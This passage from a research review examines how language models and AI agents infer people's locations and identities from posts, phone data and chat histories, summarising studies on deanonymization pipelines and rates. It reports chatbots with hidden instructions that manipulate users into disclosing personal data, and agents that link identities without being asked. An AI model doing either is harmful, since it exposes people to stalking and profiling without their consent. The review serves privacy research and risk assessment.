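Private messages could be that second source, because they often contain both names and dated places. Lena was at her mother's flat on 3 July and at the Lantern on the evening of 9 July. If someone had bought a set of phone traces without names, those two places and dates might identify hers and reveal everywhere else her phone had been. Linking unnamed text or data to a named person is called *re-identification*, and it no longer has to be done by hand. In *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, Thees, Müller and Templ (2026) had AI agents put names to simulated traces by searching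 the public web, and the agents correctly named 18 of 43 volunteers.

### Homes and clinics in the data behind tweets

Someone who already knows whose record they have can start by working out what the places mean. To show how much this reveals, Drakonakis, Ilia and colleagues (2019), in *Please Forget Where I Was Last Summer*, built LPAuditor, a program that used the coordinates attached to tweets. Until April 2015, Twitter's apps attached a phone's exact position even when the user had chosen to show only a city. Users could not see the coordinates in the app or on the website, but anyone could collect them through Twitter's data service.

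LPAuditor matches each tweet's coordinates to a postal address and merges addresses within 50 metres of each other to allow for GPS errors. To find someone's home, it takes the five places where they tweeted on the most weekends and picks the one with tweets at the widest range of hours. To find their workplace, it looks for a place where they tweet during regular hours that could be a shift. It doesn't use the text of the tweets for either.

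The researchers read tweets by hand to establish where 2,047 people lived, and LPAuditor found the correct home address for 92.5% of them. Choosing the place with the most tweets would have been right about 70% of the time. The program did as well on people with 10 to 250 tweets with location data as on those with the most. It was less accurate for workplaces, finding 55.6% of the 390 the researchers had identified, partly because people keep similar hours at work, cafés and gyms.

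These people may have been easier to locate than most, since the researchers found them by searching for phrases such as "I'm home". Drakonakis and colleagues therefore checked 100 other randomly chosen users. They confirmed the home address for 89 and could neither confirm nor rule it out for the remaining 11.

LPAuditor also looked for medical, religious and sex or nightlife venues. About 71% of the 2,047 people had tweeted from within 25 metres of one. Since they might only have been walking past, the program then searched the tweets for related words and classified 545 places as visited. The researchers read the tweets and confirmed 438 of these, or 80%. Ambiguous words such as "shot" caused some of the errors.

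In several cases the text and the coordinates together revealed more than the person had meant to tell their followers. One user complained about blood tests, and the coordinates showed that they were at a rehabilitation centre. Another was unhappy with a doctor, and the coordinates showed that the doctor's office belonged to a mental health professional.

A chat contains no coordinates unless its members share their location, so the 92.5% figure does not show how well a model could locate a person's home from what they write. One source can also fill gaps in another, which is more relevant to private messages. The message "At the doctor's again, back by four" gives no address, but an assistant that can also read the sender's calendar or taxi receipts may find it there.

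### When the points come from sentences

A phone network records a position whenever someone uses their phone, but people mention a place only when they have a reason to. Only two entries in Lena's record, the flat and the pub, are definite enough to compare with a phone trace. Having so few may not protect her for long, because two points were enough to single out 69% of the million people in the data. But the researchers took those points from the traces, so every point was correct and fell in an hour when the phone had connected to a mast. A point taken from a message might be wrong, or might fall in an hour when Lena wasn't using her phone.

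Sentences are also vaguer than phone location data. "She's in York tonight" is true of everyone else in York, and "up north for a bit" is much less precise than a group of 15 phone masts and a 15-hour window. The rest of the message history sometimes supplies the missing detail, as it did with "usual place".

Some of what people write about their whereabouts is untrue. Someone who writes "leaving now" may not have left yet, and someone who writes "working late" may be hiding where they are. Plans also change, and a model can make errors too, such as picking the wrong place named Richmond.

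On the other hand, people tend to write about whatever is out of the ordinary. In the data that Farzanehfar and colleagues used, a person's ten most visited places account for more than 85% of their activity, so a random point in a phone trace will probably fall somewhere routine. People in the group chat mention Whitby and the interview, but not that Lena slept at home on Tuesday. Unusual places are better clues, just as rarely rated films were. Messages can also explain why someone went and who was with them, which a reader would have to guess from a phone trace. Whether four places from a chat would single out more or fewer people than four from a phone trace depends on which of these differences matters most.

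### How a location record can hurt someone

Someone who wants to find Lena needs a place that is both current and precise, which few messages provide. But people don't move often, so a correct home address can remain useful to a stalker for years. If someone has moved to get away from him, a friend who mentions the new street can expose them.

Knowing a person's routine is useful even without up-to-date information. Anyone who knows that Lena is at the Lantern every Thursday at seven can wait outside, or break into her flat while she is out. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) describes how an attacker could use public facts about a person to work out the route and timetable of their daily commute, and then follow them. People's movements are regular enough for this to be a realistic concern. *Measuring Large-Scale Social Networks with High Resolution* cites a study of 50,000 phone users which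 concluded that human movements are at most 93% predictable. Language models that tried to guess people's next check-in scored far below that theoretical ceiling, but a stalker needs to predict only one regular appointment.

Some places remain sensitive long after a visit. Messages about Tuesday appointments may reveal that someone is having treatment, and "can't do Friday lunchtimes" may indicate their religion. If Tom mentions a lost voice and sore feet the day after a march, a reader who knows when the march took place can guess that he was there. Drakonakis and colleagues suggest that an insurer, a potential employer or a repressive government could use such information, although they report no actual cases. They also point out that this information does not expire, since people may still face stigma over an illness that was cured years ago. Old messages are therefore as dangerous as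 new ones for revealing sensitive facts, even though they are mostly useless for finding someone.

A location record also exposes the people someone meets. Researchers have predicted friendships from location data, according to Farzanehfar and colleagues. An analyst using phone traces has to infer a relationship from two people repeatedly being in the same place at the same time, but people often state it outright in messages. Priya's report of the quiz shows that Lena was in the pub with her. That is harmless for a quiz, but it would matter if one of them was a journalist's source, was organising a union or had told a jealous partner that she was somewhere else. The person exposed this way may never have written in the chat.

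Wrong answers can do as much damage as right ones. Suppose a model concludes from Tom's remark about the District line that Lena was in London on Friday, when she was at an interview in Yorkshire. A suspicious partner whom Lena had told the truth would think she was lying. A wrong address could send an angry man to a stranger's door. People also tend to trust answers that look precise. The Supreme Court of California thought few juries could avoid giving too much weight to a number presented as a measure of guilt. A jury at least hears from the defence, whereas Lena could not correct a record she did not know existed.

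Some users of such a record don't need to be sure it is right. Drakonakis and colleagues note that an insurer setting a premium might accept even weak evidence of a clinic visit. At LPAuditor's error rate, about one in five of the visits it flagged would then count against someone who had not made them.

### The objection that somebody already knew

When a model answers a simple question from the group's messages, it discloses nothing new to the group's members. Daniel told the group that Lena was at her mother's, and Priya told them that she had come to the quiz, so each fact had already reached the people it was meant for. If Maya has forgotten when Lena is coming back and asks her assistant, she learns only what Daniel has already told her.

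The argument that an answer reveals nothing new to the people in a chat is much weaker when the answer combines several messages, because those people did not all know the same things. Priya and Tom knew that Bean was at her mum's, but Daniel had mentioned the flat in Whitby only to Maya. Tom knew whether he had meant Lena or Hana. Daniel had received or written every message on his phone, but he had probably forgotten many of them and had never put them in order. Someone who searches his phone can get a dated list that nobody in the group could have recited.

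Friends also decide whom to tell. If Lena's former partner called Daniel to ask where she was, Daniel could refuse, or warn her. The former partner avoids that conversation if he can ask an assistant on Daniel's phone. *Profiling for Pennies* describes a similar problem with public information, where an attacker can follow links between someone's professional, academic and personal pages and combine information the person had kept separate. Family and work chats on one phone are easier to combine, since nobody has to find them first.

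The effort of profiling people from their messages used to protect them. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) reports that researchers considered profiling from unstructured text too laborious for large-scale use until language models changed that. LPAuditor, which worked with coordinates, needed less than a minute for half of the users in its speed test. It could not have processed a chat history in the same way, because a message like "her mum's till Sunday" contains no coordinates. A language model can at least attempt it, with the error rates already described. Language models therefore make it newly possible to collect and search these facts, even when people had already shared every one of them.

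ITIF, by contrast, argues that because information is already in circulation, privacy laws should prohibit harmful uses, such as discrimination by health insurers against people with certain conditions, rather than try to control how information moves. That could work for an insurer, which has to justify its decisions to a regulator. It would do less to stop a former partner, because stalking is already a crime in many countries and nobody may find out about his search until he arrives in Whitby.

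## Experiments on locating and naming the writers of texts

A thief with a leaked file of messages but no contact list would want to know where the writer lives and who they are. Researchers have tested whether language models can infer both, mostly using public posts. *Attribute inference* means guessing an unstated fact about a person, such as their home city or age, from what they wrote. *Re-identification* means identifying the writer by name.

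### Where Reddit users live

In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues ran the experiment that most later work builds on. They took 520 random Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016, and asked nine language models to guess eight facts about each writer, including location, age, sex and income. In one example, a user complains about a junction on the way to work where they always get stuck "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4, the best of the nine models, guessed Melbourne, where hook turns are particularly common.

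Two of the researchers read the Reddit profiles, noted every fact they could work out and rated how certain they were. They could see which forum each comment came from, which the models could not, and they could search the web for the hardest cases. Nobody asked the users where they lived, so a correct answer means that GPT-4 agreed with a careful human reader. When the researchers labelled about a quarter of the data a second time, the two readers agreed on 222 of 246 facts. If a user had lied about living in Texas, the readers and the model could all have given the same wrong answer.

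GPT-4's first guess at location was right 86.2% of the time. People usually quote its results across all eight kinds of fact, where its first guess was right 85.5% of the time and one of its first three guesses was right 95.2% of the time. First-guess accuracy ranged from 62.5% for income to 97.8% for sex.

That percentage covers only the 232 people whose location the readers could work out with reasonable certainty, so GPT-4 correctly located about 200 of the 520 people, or 38%. The share is probably lower for Reddit as a whole, because Staab and colleagues used comments only from 381 forums that were likely to contain personal facts. Many of these forums are about one city, state or country, such as those for Houston and Melbourne.

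The correct answer was usually a city. If someone lived in Cleveland and GPT-4 said "Ohio", the researchers counted the answer as less precise rather than correct. When the reader had noted only a country, the researchers accepted a city in that country, so "London" was correct for "United Kingdom" even though the person might have lived in Glasgow.

"Location" here also meant where someone lived, not where they were on a given day. For Lena, the right answer would have been York throughout July, including the days she spent in Whitby. Her former partner would learn nothing from that answer, but the thief with the leaked file would learn which city to start with and would need other clues to get any closer.

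GPT-4 did this with little text. The researchers left out profiles longer than about four and a half pages, and most of those they kept were much shorter. A private message history may run to thousands of pages, which gives a model more chances to find a clue. But friends who live in the same city have little reason to name it in their messages, whereas people posting in a city's forum are often writing about that city.

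### What it cost

The two readers spent 112 hours on the 520 profiles, which would cost $2,240 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 took 27.5 minutes and cost about $20. The claim that it was 240 times faster and 100 times cheaper is based on these figures.

The readers took 13 minutes per profile on average, while GPT-4 took between 5 and 20 seconds. Some of the difference comes from sending GPT-4 eight profiles at once and from having the readers rate every fact for certainty and difficulty.

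The saving from using GPT-4 instead of human readers matters most to someone with many targets. A thief could have profiled 10,000 people with GPT-4 for less than $400, while paying human readers would have cost about $43,000. The saving matters little to a jealous partner with only one target.

### Chatbots that draw people out

Staab and colleagues also tested whether a chatbot could steer a conversation so that the user gave away their location, age and sex. They thought it would be unethical to try this on real people, so they had GPT-4 play both sides. One copy asked friendly questions about topics such as traffic or local beer. The other played an invented person and had instructions not to reveal the three facts. The questioner guessed the location correctly in 60.3% of 224 conversations. This is weak evidence about people, who may be more suspicious or more talkative than a model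 playing a part.

Two years later, other researchers ran such an experiment with people, reported in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025). Each of the 502 participants chatted with one of 12 chatbots, three of them ordinary and nine with hidden instructions to collect personal data. More than 90% of the people who talked to one of the nine disclosed some personal data, while 24% did so when the researchers offered a form instead. Participants most often disclosed their age, hobbies and country. They noticed when a chatbot asked bluntly, and some said they had given false information. Chatbots that relied on reciprocity collected less than the blunt ones but more than the ordinary ones, and participants considered them the least risky of the nine.

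This experiment measured what people will tell a chatbot, not what a model can infer. Knowing someone's country is also much less precise than knowing their address. The method could still work in a messaging app, where a person may not realise that a friendly new contact is a model. Learning about Lena doesn't require this method, because her friends have already written about her without anyone steering them.

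### After the place names are gone

*Redaction* means removing names, places and other explicit identifiers from a text. Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments through a commercial Microsoft tool that replaced places, addresses, people, organisations, events, dates and numbers with asterisks. They set a low confidence threshold for removing words, and the tool also removed words such as "husband". GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from about 86% to about 55%.

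The redaction tool worked best on facts people had stated openly. It cut GPT-4's accuracy from 85.0% to 43.9% on the easiest facts, but only from 69.2% to 61.5% on the hardest. The hardest group contained only 13 facts, of which GPT-4 got nine right before redaction and eight afterwards, so it is weak evidence that redaction hardly affects subtle clues. The result for location as a whole rests on many more cases and is better evidence that dialect and local habits can reveal a city after its name has been removed.

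### Later tests with newer models

Several groups have since repeated or extended the Reddit experiment. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) tested ten models that anyone can download, from Llama 2 to Gemma 4, on 525 invented comments that Staab and colleagues had published in place of the private originals. GPT-4 had scored 73.7% on these comments in 2023. Newer and larger models generally did better, but Gemma 4 12B beat the larger Qwen3 14B, and Llama 2 13B did worse than several smaller models. Makhlouf and colleagues ran all ten models on their own hardware, where no company could refuse or record a request.

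In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) repeated the 2023 method with GPT-4o on a different set of invented profiles and got 88.7% of facts right across eight categories. This is higher than the earlier 85.5%, but they marked more generously, accepting a location that was right at a coarser level, so "Ohio" could count for someone in Cleveland.

They also looked at where in a person's history the evidence was. Using real Reddit histories, they built a system that had to cite the posts behind each guess about age or sex. It typically cited about 3% of a person's posts. Given only those posts, GPT-4o guessed correctly 51.9% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the same number of posts picked at random. For the invented profiles, where the guesses included location, the figures were 58.2% and 4.9%. When their system could search the whole history, it scored 84.6% on the real profiles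 and 86.7% on the invented ones. If private messages are similar, a small leak that included the right messages could reveal a good deal about someone, though less than their whole history would.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, let a model choose which facts to report. Their system, AutoProfiler, divides the work among four AI agents that plan the search, collect posts, extract facts and resolve contradictions. They ran it with GPT-4 on 250 real Reddit users who had written an average of 857 posts and comments. Two of the researchers checked 1,000 of its inferences by hand. The system had rated about 98% of them high-confidence, and the researchers judged all of those correct.

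AutoProfiler's near-perfect score shows that it seldom made things up, not that it would nearly always find someone's home. Unlike the models in the 2023 experiment, it could skip any fact that was hard to infer, and the check could not detect what it had missed. Du and colleagues estimate that it worked more than 120 times faster than human profilers at a fiftieth of the cost, which is broadly in line with the 2023 estimate.

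The main results in these follow-ups come from GPT-4, GPT-4o and fairly small open models, all well behind the best models of late 2026. They confirm that the 2023 result did not depend on one dataset, but they probably understate what a current assistant can do. Models can now also accept much more text at once, which is particularly relevant to message histories. Staab and colleagues had a limit of four and a half pages. By the same measure, Gemma 4 12B can accept almost 400, though it may not use them all well.

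### Putting a name to an account

A home city and an occupation may describe thousands of people, so a model has to compare the writer with possible matches to find the right one. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues tested this in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), using LinkedIn, where people publish their careers under their own names, and Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. They started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and tried to find each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News.

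The system works in four stages:

- **Extract.** A model summarises what each account reveals about its owner, such as jobs, interests and places.
- **Search.** Software turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar people get similar lists, and picks out the 100 closest candidates.
- **Reason.** A model compares the candidates and chooses one or none. A stronger model then checks the choice.
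- **Calibrate.** The system gives each match a confidence score, and the researchers discard matches below a chosen level.

The chosen level determines how many wrong matches the system makes. *Precision* is the share of its matches that are right, and *recall* is the share of the possible correct matches that it made. At 99% precision, recall was 45.1%, so the system matched about 445 of the 987 people correctly and four or five wrongly, and gave no answer for the rest.

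| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older matching method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| With brief reasoning | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| With longer reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The figures of 0.1% and 45.1% come from two different methods, not from two points in time. The older method adapts the one Narayanan and Shmatikov used on Netflix ratings. It reduces each person to a checklist of 332 items, such as cities, employers and programming languages, and so loses most of what people write. Some of the improvement is due to this weak baseline. The rise from 4.4% to 45.1% is more informative, because both systems had the same summaries and only one could reason about the candidates.

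Each person in this test had linked to their LinkedIn page from their Hacker News profile, so the researchers knew the right answers. A model removed the links, names and other direct identifiers before the test. Lermen and colleagues accept that people who link their accounts like this are probably easier to find than those who want to stay anonymous, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should be about the same for both groups.

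Even if they are right about that, a match would be less reliable for people who try to hide. If these people were ten times harder to find and the number of wrong matches stayed the same, the system would correctly identify about 45 people and still make four or five mistakes, so its precision would fall from 99% to about 91%.

Another complication is that the person may not be among the candidates at all. In the Hacker News test, everyone had an account to find. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the more general case:

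precision = πR ÷ (πR + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of people who have a match among the candidates. The system matches a share R of them correctly and a share W wrongly. Among people without a match, F is the share for whom it picks a candidate anyway.

Suppose, with invented rates, that a system matches 45% of the people who have a profile in the set being searched to the right profile (R) and 0.45% of them to a wrong one (W). It also matches 0.5% of the people who have no profile there (F). If everyone has a profile in the set, precision, the share of the system's matches that are correct, is 99%. If only one person in 100 does, precision falls to 47%. A thief who compares leaked chats with LinkedIn profiles cannot tell which of these situations he is in.

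An attacker could require more confidence before accepting a match. In a test on Reddit accounts, Lermen and colleagues calculated that their system could keep 90% precision even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, but it would then find only about 9% of the true matches.

### When people reveal less about themselves

The system matched a much smaller share of users when the accounts contained only opinions about films. Lermen and colleagues took 9,781 Reddit users who had posted in the site's main film forum and in at least one of five smaller ones. They treated each person's posts in the main forum and the smaller ones as two accounts and tried to match them. With longer reasoning, the system matched 2.8% of the users at 99% precision, and the older method matched none.

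Nearly half of these users had mentioned only one film in both places. At 90% precision, the system found 3.1% of the users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

A private chat is likely to contain more useful clues than a film forum, but a clue helps to name someone only if it also appears somewhere with their name attached. A LinkedIn profile, for example, can match a mention of an employer or university, but probably not a mention of getting stitches or going to a pub quiz.

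Lermen and colleagues also split Reddit accounts by date into two halves a year apart. Their best system matched the halves for a third of the users at 99% precision. This should worry anyone who has opened a new account to get away from someone, because they probably still have the same job, hobbies and turns of phrase, even though the new account may contain nothing about the old one.

In a further test, an AI agent could search the web and had no fixed list of candidates. It correctly named 226 of 338 Hacker News users who had also linked to their own LinkedIn pages, and got 25 wrong. Each attempt cost $1 to $4. The agent did less well on 33 redacted interviews in which scientists had told a chatbot about their research. The researchers believe it named nine correctly and two wrongly, but they had no official list to check against. The interviews are closer to private conversation than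 forum posts are, but scientists are unusually easy to find this way because they publish the work they talk about.

People might also be identifiable from how they talk. *SPARC* (Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell if two podcast transcripts came from the same speaker. When the transcripts came from different episodes, the two best models were wrong about 25% to 29% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Those error rates are far too high to pick one person out of a crowd, since at least 2,500 of 10,000 strangers would be mistaken for the speaker. The samples to be matched were about 200 words long, and the best models lost the most accuracy when the researchers cut these to 50 words. Most text messages are even shorter, although a thief could combine many of them.

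### Links that nobody asked for

A model may also reveal someone's identity to a user who didn't ask for it. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) first tests AI agents on a version of the Netflix problem, then studies this unrequested identification.

For the Netflix test, researchers drew 1,000 subscribers at random and took a few of each person's ratings. They changed half of the ratings by one star and shifted the dates by up to 21 days. An agent then had to find the person those ratings came from. Given only two ratings, GPT-5 found the right person 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% for a version of Narayanan and Shmatikov's method.

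The older method scored 56.0% when it allowed dates to be wrong by up to 14 days, but some were off by as much as 21. Allowing for 21 days raised its score to 60.2%, which is the fairer figure to compare with GPT-5's. GPT-5's advantage also almost disappeared with eight ratings, when it scored 99.0% and the older method 98.8%. Claude 4.5 did worse than GPT-5 with two ratings, averaging only 53.3%. The agents' main advantage may be convenience, because they needed only general instructions in plain English, while an expert had to design the older method.

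Ko and colleagues then built InferLink, a set of tests in which an agent receives two small tables of invented records, one of them without names. Exactly one person appears in both tables, and the agent could identify them by matching unusual details. In some versions the user asks the agent to find that person, and in others the user asks an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more.

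When users asked only the ordinary question, Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 77% of cases, o4-mini in 40% and GPT-5 in 13%. In tests that used clues about place and time, such as when someone started work or entered a restricted area, Claude 4.5 identified the person in 14 of 20 cases, and GPT-5 and o4-mini in five each. When the user asked for the match without naming anyone, GPT-5's overall rate rose to 85% and Claude 4.5's to 92%.

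Unrequested linking by assistants is a concern, but these rates are weak evidence of how often it would happen in practice. Each table had only ten rows, and the researchers made sure that a match existed and chose business questions that required both tables. An agent asked whether reviewers spend more has a good reason to check which reviewers are also customers.

Something similar could happen with private messages. If Maya asked her assistant to find an evening when everyone could meet, it might work out where Lena was each day that week and mention it in the answer. Maya would not have asked for Lena's movements, and might not have wanted to know them.

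Ko and colleagues also tested less tidy material. They selected 40 search histories that AOL had released in 2006, choosing ones that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests. An agent with web access named the people behind ten of them, and the researchers could confirm each name from public sources. They then masked the names in 30 ChatGPT conversations and gave them all to an agent at once. It correctly named one person, a member of the researchers' own group who had mentioned enough about research topics, workplace and dates to match a public career history. Most of the other conversations had only enough detail to narrow the writer down to a broad group. Ordinary conversations gave the agent much less identifying information than the specially chosen search histories.

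### From coordinates to a name

Thees and colleagues had AI agents identify people from location data instead of text. They simulated three weeks of phone location traces for 43 volunteers, based on the volunteers' real homes and workplaces in Switzerland. The agents used the times of day when the phone was at each place to work out where each person probably lived and worked, then searched public registers, company websites and social media for someone who matched both places. The agents correctly named 18 of the volunteers.

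The researchers had searched the web themselves and concluded that only 25 of the volunteers could be named from public information. The agents correctly named 18 of those 25 (72%) and gave only one wrong name. For four more people, they found the right household but could not tell which member owned the phone. Each attempt took 17 minutes on average and cost $2.24.

This was a harder test than matching accounts from a prepared list, because the volunteers had not been chosen for being easy to find online. But it was easier in other ways. About half of them lived in single-household buildings, and Switzerland has a national register that shows how many homes a building contains. The traces also had fewer errors than real ones would. Thees and colleagues did not time human investigators on the same task, so the price and speed cannot be compared directly with human work.

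A phrase in a chat like "the flat beside the harbour" would not be enough to look up a resident. If a friend had written out the full address, someone could search for it but might find the wrong person. For example, a search for the flat in Whitby would lead to Lena's mother.

### People who did not write the text

In the experiments on posts and transcripts, the subject was the writer or speaker. A model that did the same with Daniel's messages would try to work out where Daniel lives, and what he wrote about Whitby might lead it to the wrong answer.

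Lermen and colleagues say their problem covers text written by or about a person, but they tested it on people's own posts and profiles. In the web search test, they left in the names of people the writer knew because they reasoned that these names alone could not identify the writer. A friend's name was therefore another clue about the writer, but the researchers did not measure what the posts revealed about the friend.

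InferLink is closer to Lena's situation, since the people in its tables did not write the records about themselves. But each row of a table already groups the facts about one person. In a group chat, the model has to work out which facts are about whom, and the best memory system in the GroupMemBench tests answered fewer than half of all questions correctly.

In other respects, Lena may be easier to find than a stranger on Reddit. Daniel's contacts give her full name, so someone with his phone doesn't need to re-identify her. Her friends say outright that she is at her mother's, whereas a model has to guess a Reddit user's city from a remark about traffic. The figure for someone in her position could therefore be higher or lower than the 86.2% for Reddit users. A search for Lena would depend mainly on working out which of Daniel's remarks are about her and whether they are still true, and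 the Reddit experiment tested neither.

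## Studies of volunteers' own phones and chat histories

Volunteers who share their own data can say whether a model is right about them, unlike the Reddit users. Several research groups have run studies with such volunteers, using their phones and their conversations with ChatGPT.

### What an app can infer from a phone

Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, built an app called PRIVA-SEE to find out what an advertising company could learn from the data that people let phone apps read. They paid 465 adults in the United States $15 each to install it. The app read up to 5,000 contacts, up to 5,000 calendar entries and reminders, ten photos and the phone's current position, but not past positions or message archives. Because it favoured photos likely to be sensitive, it read a few screenshots of messages, but these featured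 in only 1.3% of cases.

The app sent the data to a university's servers, where two open models analysed it. Llama 3.3 70B processed the contacts, calendar and position, and Llama 3.2 Vision 90B processed the photos. The system then picked the five inferences about each person that seemed most sensitive, specific and accurate. All this took less than three minutes on average. Each participant rated their own five inferences, about 2,325 in total.

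Location was the most common subject, with 574 inferences, or 24.7% of the total. These ranged from saying that someone lived in a suburb to giving a street address. About 44 inferences, or 1.9% of the total, contained an exact address. These figures measure how often the models commented on location, not how well they can work it out. The app had supplied the phone's position and the researchers' software had already converted it into an address, so some of these inferences may have needed little more than a look-up. A model reading Daniel's messages would not be given a position or an address to start from.

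Participants rated 48.8% of the inferences as accurate, 16.7% as somewhat accurate and 30.9% as somewhat or extremely inaccurate. The ratings cover every subject from religion to debt, so they don't measure accuracy on location alone. Radway and colleagues compare them with an earlier finding that large data brokers got people's gender and age band right only 24.4% of the time. That comparison favors PRIVA-SEE, because the brokers had to answer fixed questions and PRIVA-SEE wasn't limited to set topics. About 24% of its inferences were also about "you or someone close to you", which is easier to get right than a statement about "you".

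However, Llama 3.3 dates from 2024 and is much less capable than current models, and a company could analyse far more than ten photos. The researchers therefore treat their results as the minimum a large company could achieve.

Many of the inferences concerned other people. Excluding hedged inferences, 9.6% referred to a family member or a relationship and 2.2% to a child, with some overlap. In one case, a calendar entry consisting of a name and the word "Ultrasound" led to the inference that the participant's sister-in-law, who had not installed anything herself, was pregnant. Daniel's calendar could similarly contain "Lena to Whitby", and he might let an app read it without thinking of her.

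### Errors about dates and people

The researchers also grouped participants' explanations of what was wrong with the inferences and the reasoning the models gave for them. The largest group, at 33.3%, was wrong assumptions about income. The model had the date or time wrong in 18.7% of cases and attached a correct fact to the wrong person in 11.9%. One error could belong to several groups.

Radway and colleagues call the errors about dates and people "accurate-adjacent" because the inferences could still be valuable to an advertiser. For example, a model inferred from photos of someone standing beside a horse that the participant might own or ride one. The person in the photos was the participant's daughter, so an advertisement for riding boots would still have reached the right household.

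A location inferred for the wrong day or person is usually useless to someone trying to find Lena, and it can mislead them. If a model mistakes last July's visit to Whitby for one this July, it places her there while she is at home in York. If it attributes Maya's message "I'm at mum's all week" to Lena, it wrongly adds a week there to Lena's record and omits it from Maya's. An advertiser can tolerate either mistake, but Lena may have to explain it to a suspicious partner.

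Two smaller groups of errors are also relevant to messages. In 3.4% of cases, the model assumed that the phone's current position was the user's home. One participant corrected it: "I am currently in a doctor's office, not my home." The model had missed the more sensitive fact that the participant was at a doctor's office. In another 4.5%, the model confused the relationship between two people. One participant complained that they had received a message in the data, not written it. The same confusion could put Maya in Whitby, and it happened here with a system that had seen hardly any messages.

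None of these percentages is specific to location, and participants were describing errors in calendars and photos. The percentages still show that errors involving dates and people occur in real personal data as well as in the artificial conversations researchers use to test memory systems.

### Guessing a country from ChatGPT histories

A chatbot history may contain years of questions about work, health and family, though it has no contact list and usually no coordinates. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected complete ChatGPT histories from volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. A model classed 34.5% of the volunteers' 1.24 million messages as containing personal information. It classed about 11% of those, roughly 47,000 messages or one in 26 overall, as revealing location or movements. The true number is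 probably lower, because the model was instructed to assume that whatever users asked about concerned themselves. A question about hotels in Lisbon might have counted even if someone else was travelling.

The researchers then filtered the histories and asked Llama 3.3 70B to guess which country each of 1,057 users lived in. The model could name any country. Its guess matched the country the user had stated in a survey for 857 users, or 81%.

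Zaman and Garimella report this result as a weighted F1 score of 0.86. F1 combines precision and recall. For Pakistan, precision was 0.98, so nearly everyone the model placed there did live there, but recall was only 0.53, so it missed almost half of the Pakistani users. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

and it gives 0.69 for Pakistan. The ordinary average of the two figures would be 0.755. F1 is lower because it penalises a model that does well on one measure and badly on the other.

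The weighted score is the average of the four countries' F1 scores, weighted by number of users. It was higher than 81% partly because many of the wrong guesses were countries outside the study. Placing a Pakistani user in the United States, for example, lowered recall for Pakistan but did not lower precision for any of the four countries. The 81% is easier to interpret. For comparison, always guessing India would give a weighted F1 of 0.26, and a conventional program trained on vocabulary, style and topics scored 0.52.

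| Country | Users | Correct from first quarter of history | Correct from whole history | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 456 | 85% | 95% | 0.91 |
| Brazil | 205 | 94% | 81% | 0.89 |
| Nigeria | 206 | 66% | 75% | 0.85 |
| Pakistan | 190 | 41% | 53% | 0.69 |

The model guessed 59% of countries correctly from the first 5% of each history (50 messages out of 1,000, for example) and 75% from a quarter of it. The paper reports that 5% was enough for the typical user, but that calculation excludes everyone for whom the model never settled on the correct country.

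Giving the model more messages did not always improve its accuracy. It placed 94% of Brazilians correctly from the first quarter of their messages, but only 81% from all of them. A longer history contains more clues, but some can point to the wrong place.

### What the filter removed

The filtered histories, which the paper calls "sanitized", could still contain places. The filter was a model instructed to flag messages in which users stated their own age, gender, family role, religion or background, such as "As an Indian". The instructions did not mention home cities, and a question about the best bank in Lagos contains none of the listed details.

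The researchers also ran software that detects the names of people, places and organisations. The paper is inconsistent about what they did with the results. According to its introduction, they removed the names, but according to its methods section, they used the software only to study what people had disclosed. The software processed only English messages, so the names of Brazilian cities in Portuguese messages would have stayed in the data either way.

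The study is therefore good evidence that someone's country can still be obvious after their descriptions of themselves are removed, but weak evidence about what a model could infer without any place names. The redacted Reddit comments tested that better.

### Who was misplaced

The model gave the wrong country for 89 of the 190 Pakistani users and 51 of the 206 Nigerians. In a sample of the model's explanations for its guesses, Zaman and Garimella found that it tended to treat technical skill as a sign of living in the West, and fluent English without local slang or currency as a sign of living in the United States. Brazilians were easier to place because they wrote in Portuguese. The model relied on similar assumptions about gender and age, classifying almost half of the women as men and putting nobody over 45 in the right age group.

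These stereotypes explain only some of the location errors. The model named the United States or Britain for 113 people in total, fewer than the 140 Pakistanis and Nigerians it got wrong. Its precision of 0.88 for India implies that it also placed about 60 people there by mistake. The reasons a model gives for an answer are also not always what produced it.

A country is far too large an area to help anyone find Lena. A thief with leaked messages may not need a model to work out the country, since phone numbers begin with a country code. The uneven pattern of errors is still relevant, though. A model that assumes fluent English writers are American could misplace an engineer in Lahore who texts her friends in English, while correctly locating a friend who writes in Urdu. Neither of them could judge their own risk from an average accuracy figure.

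The volunteers were also writing to a chatbot, so they had to explain circumstances that a friend would already know.

### What ChatGPT saves about its users

ChatGPT's memory feature saves short statements about the user and uses them in later conversations, so the assistant does not have to reread the whole history to answer a question. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed the histories of 80 people, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had requested their data from OpenAI and donated it. They found 2,050 saved entries from 65 of the 80 people.

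Users had asked ChatGPT to save only 84 of the entries (4%), and it had saved the rest without a request. The researchers identified requests by looking for words such as "remember" and "store", so they may have missed requests worded differently.

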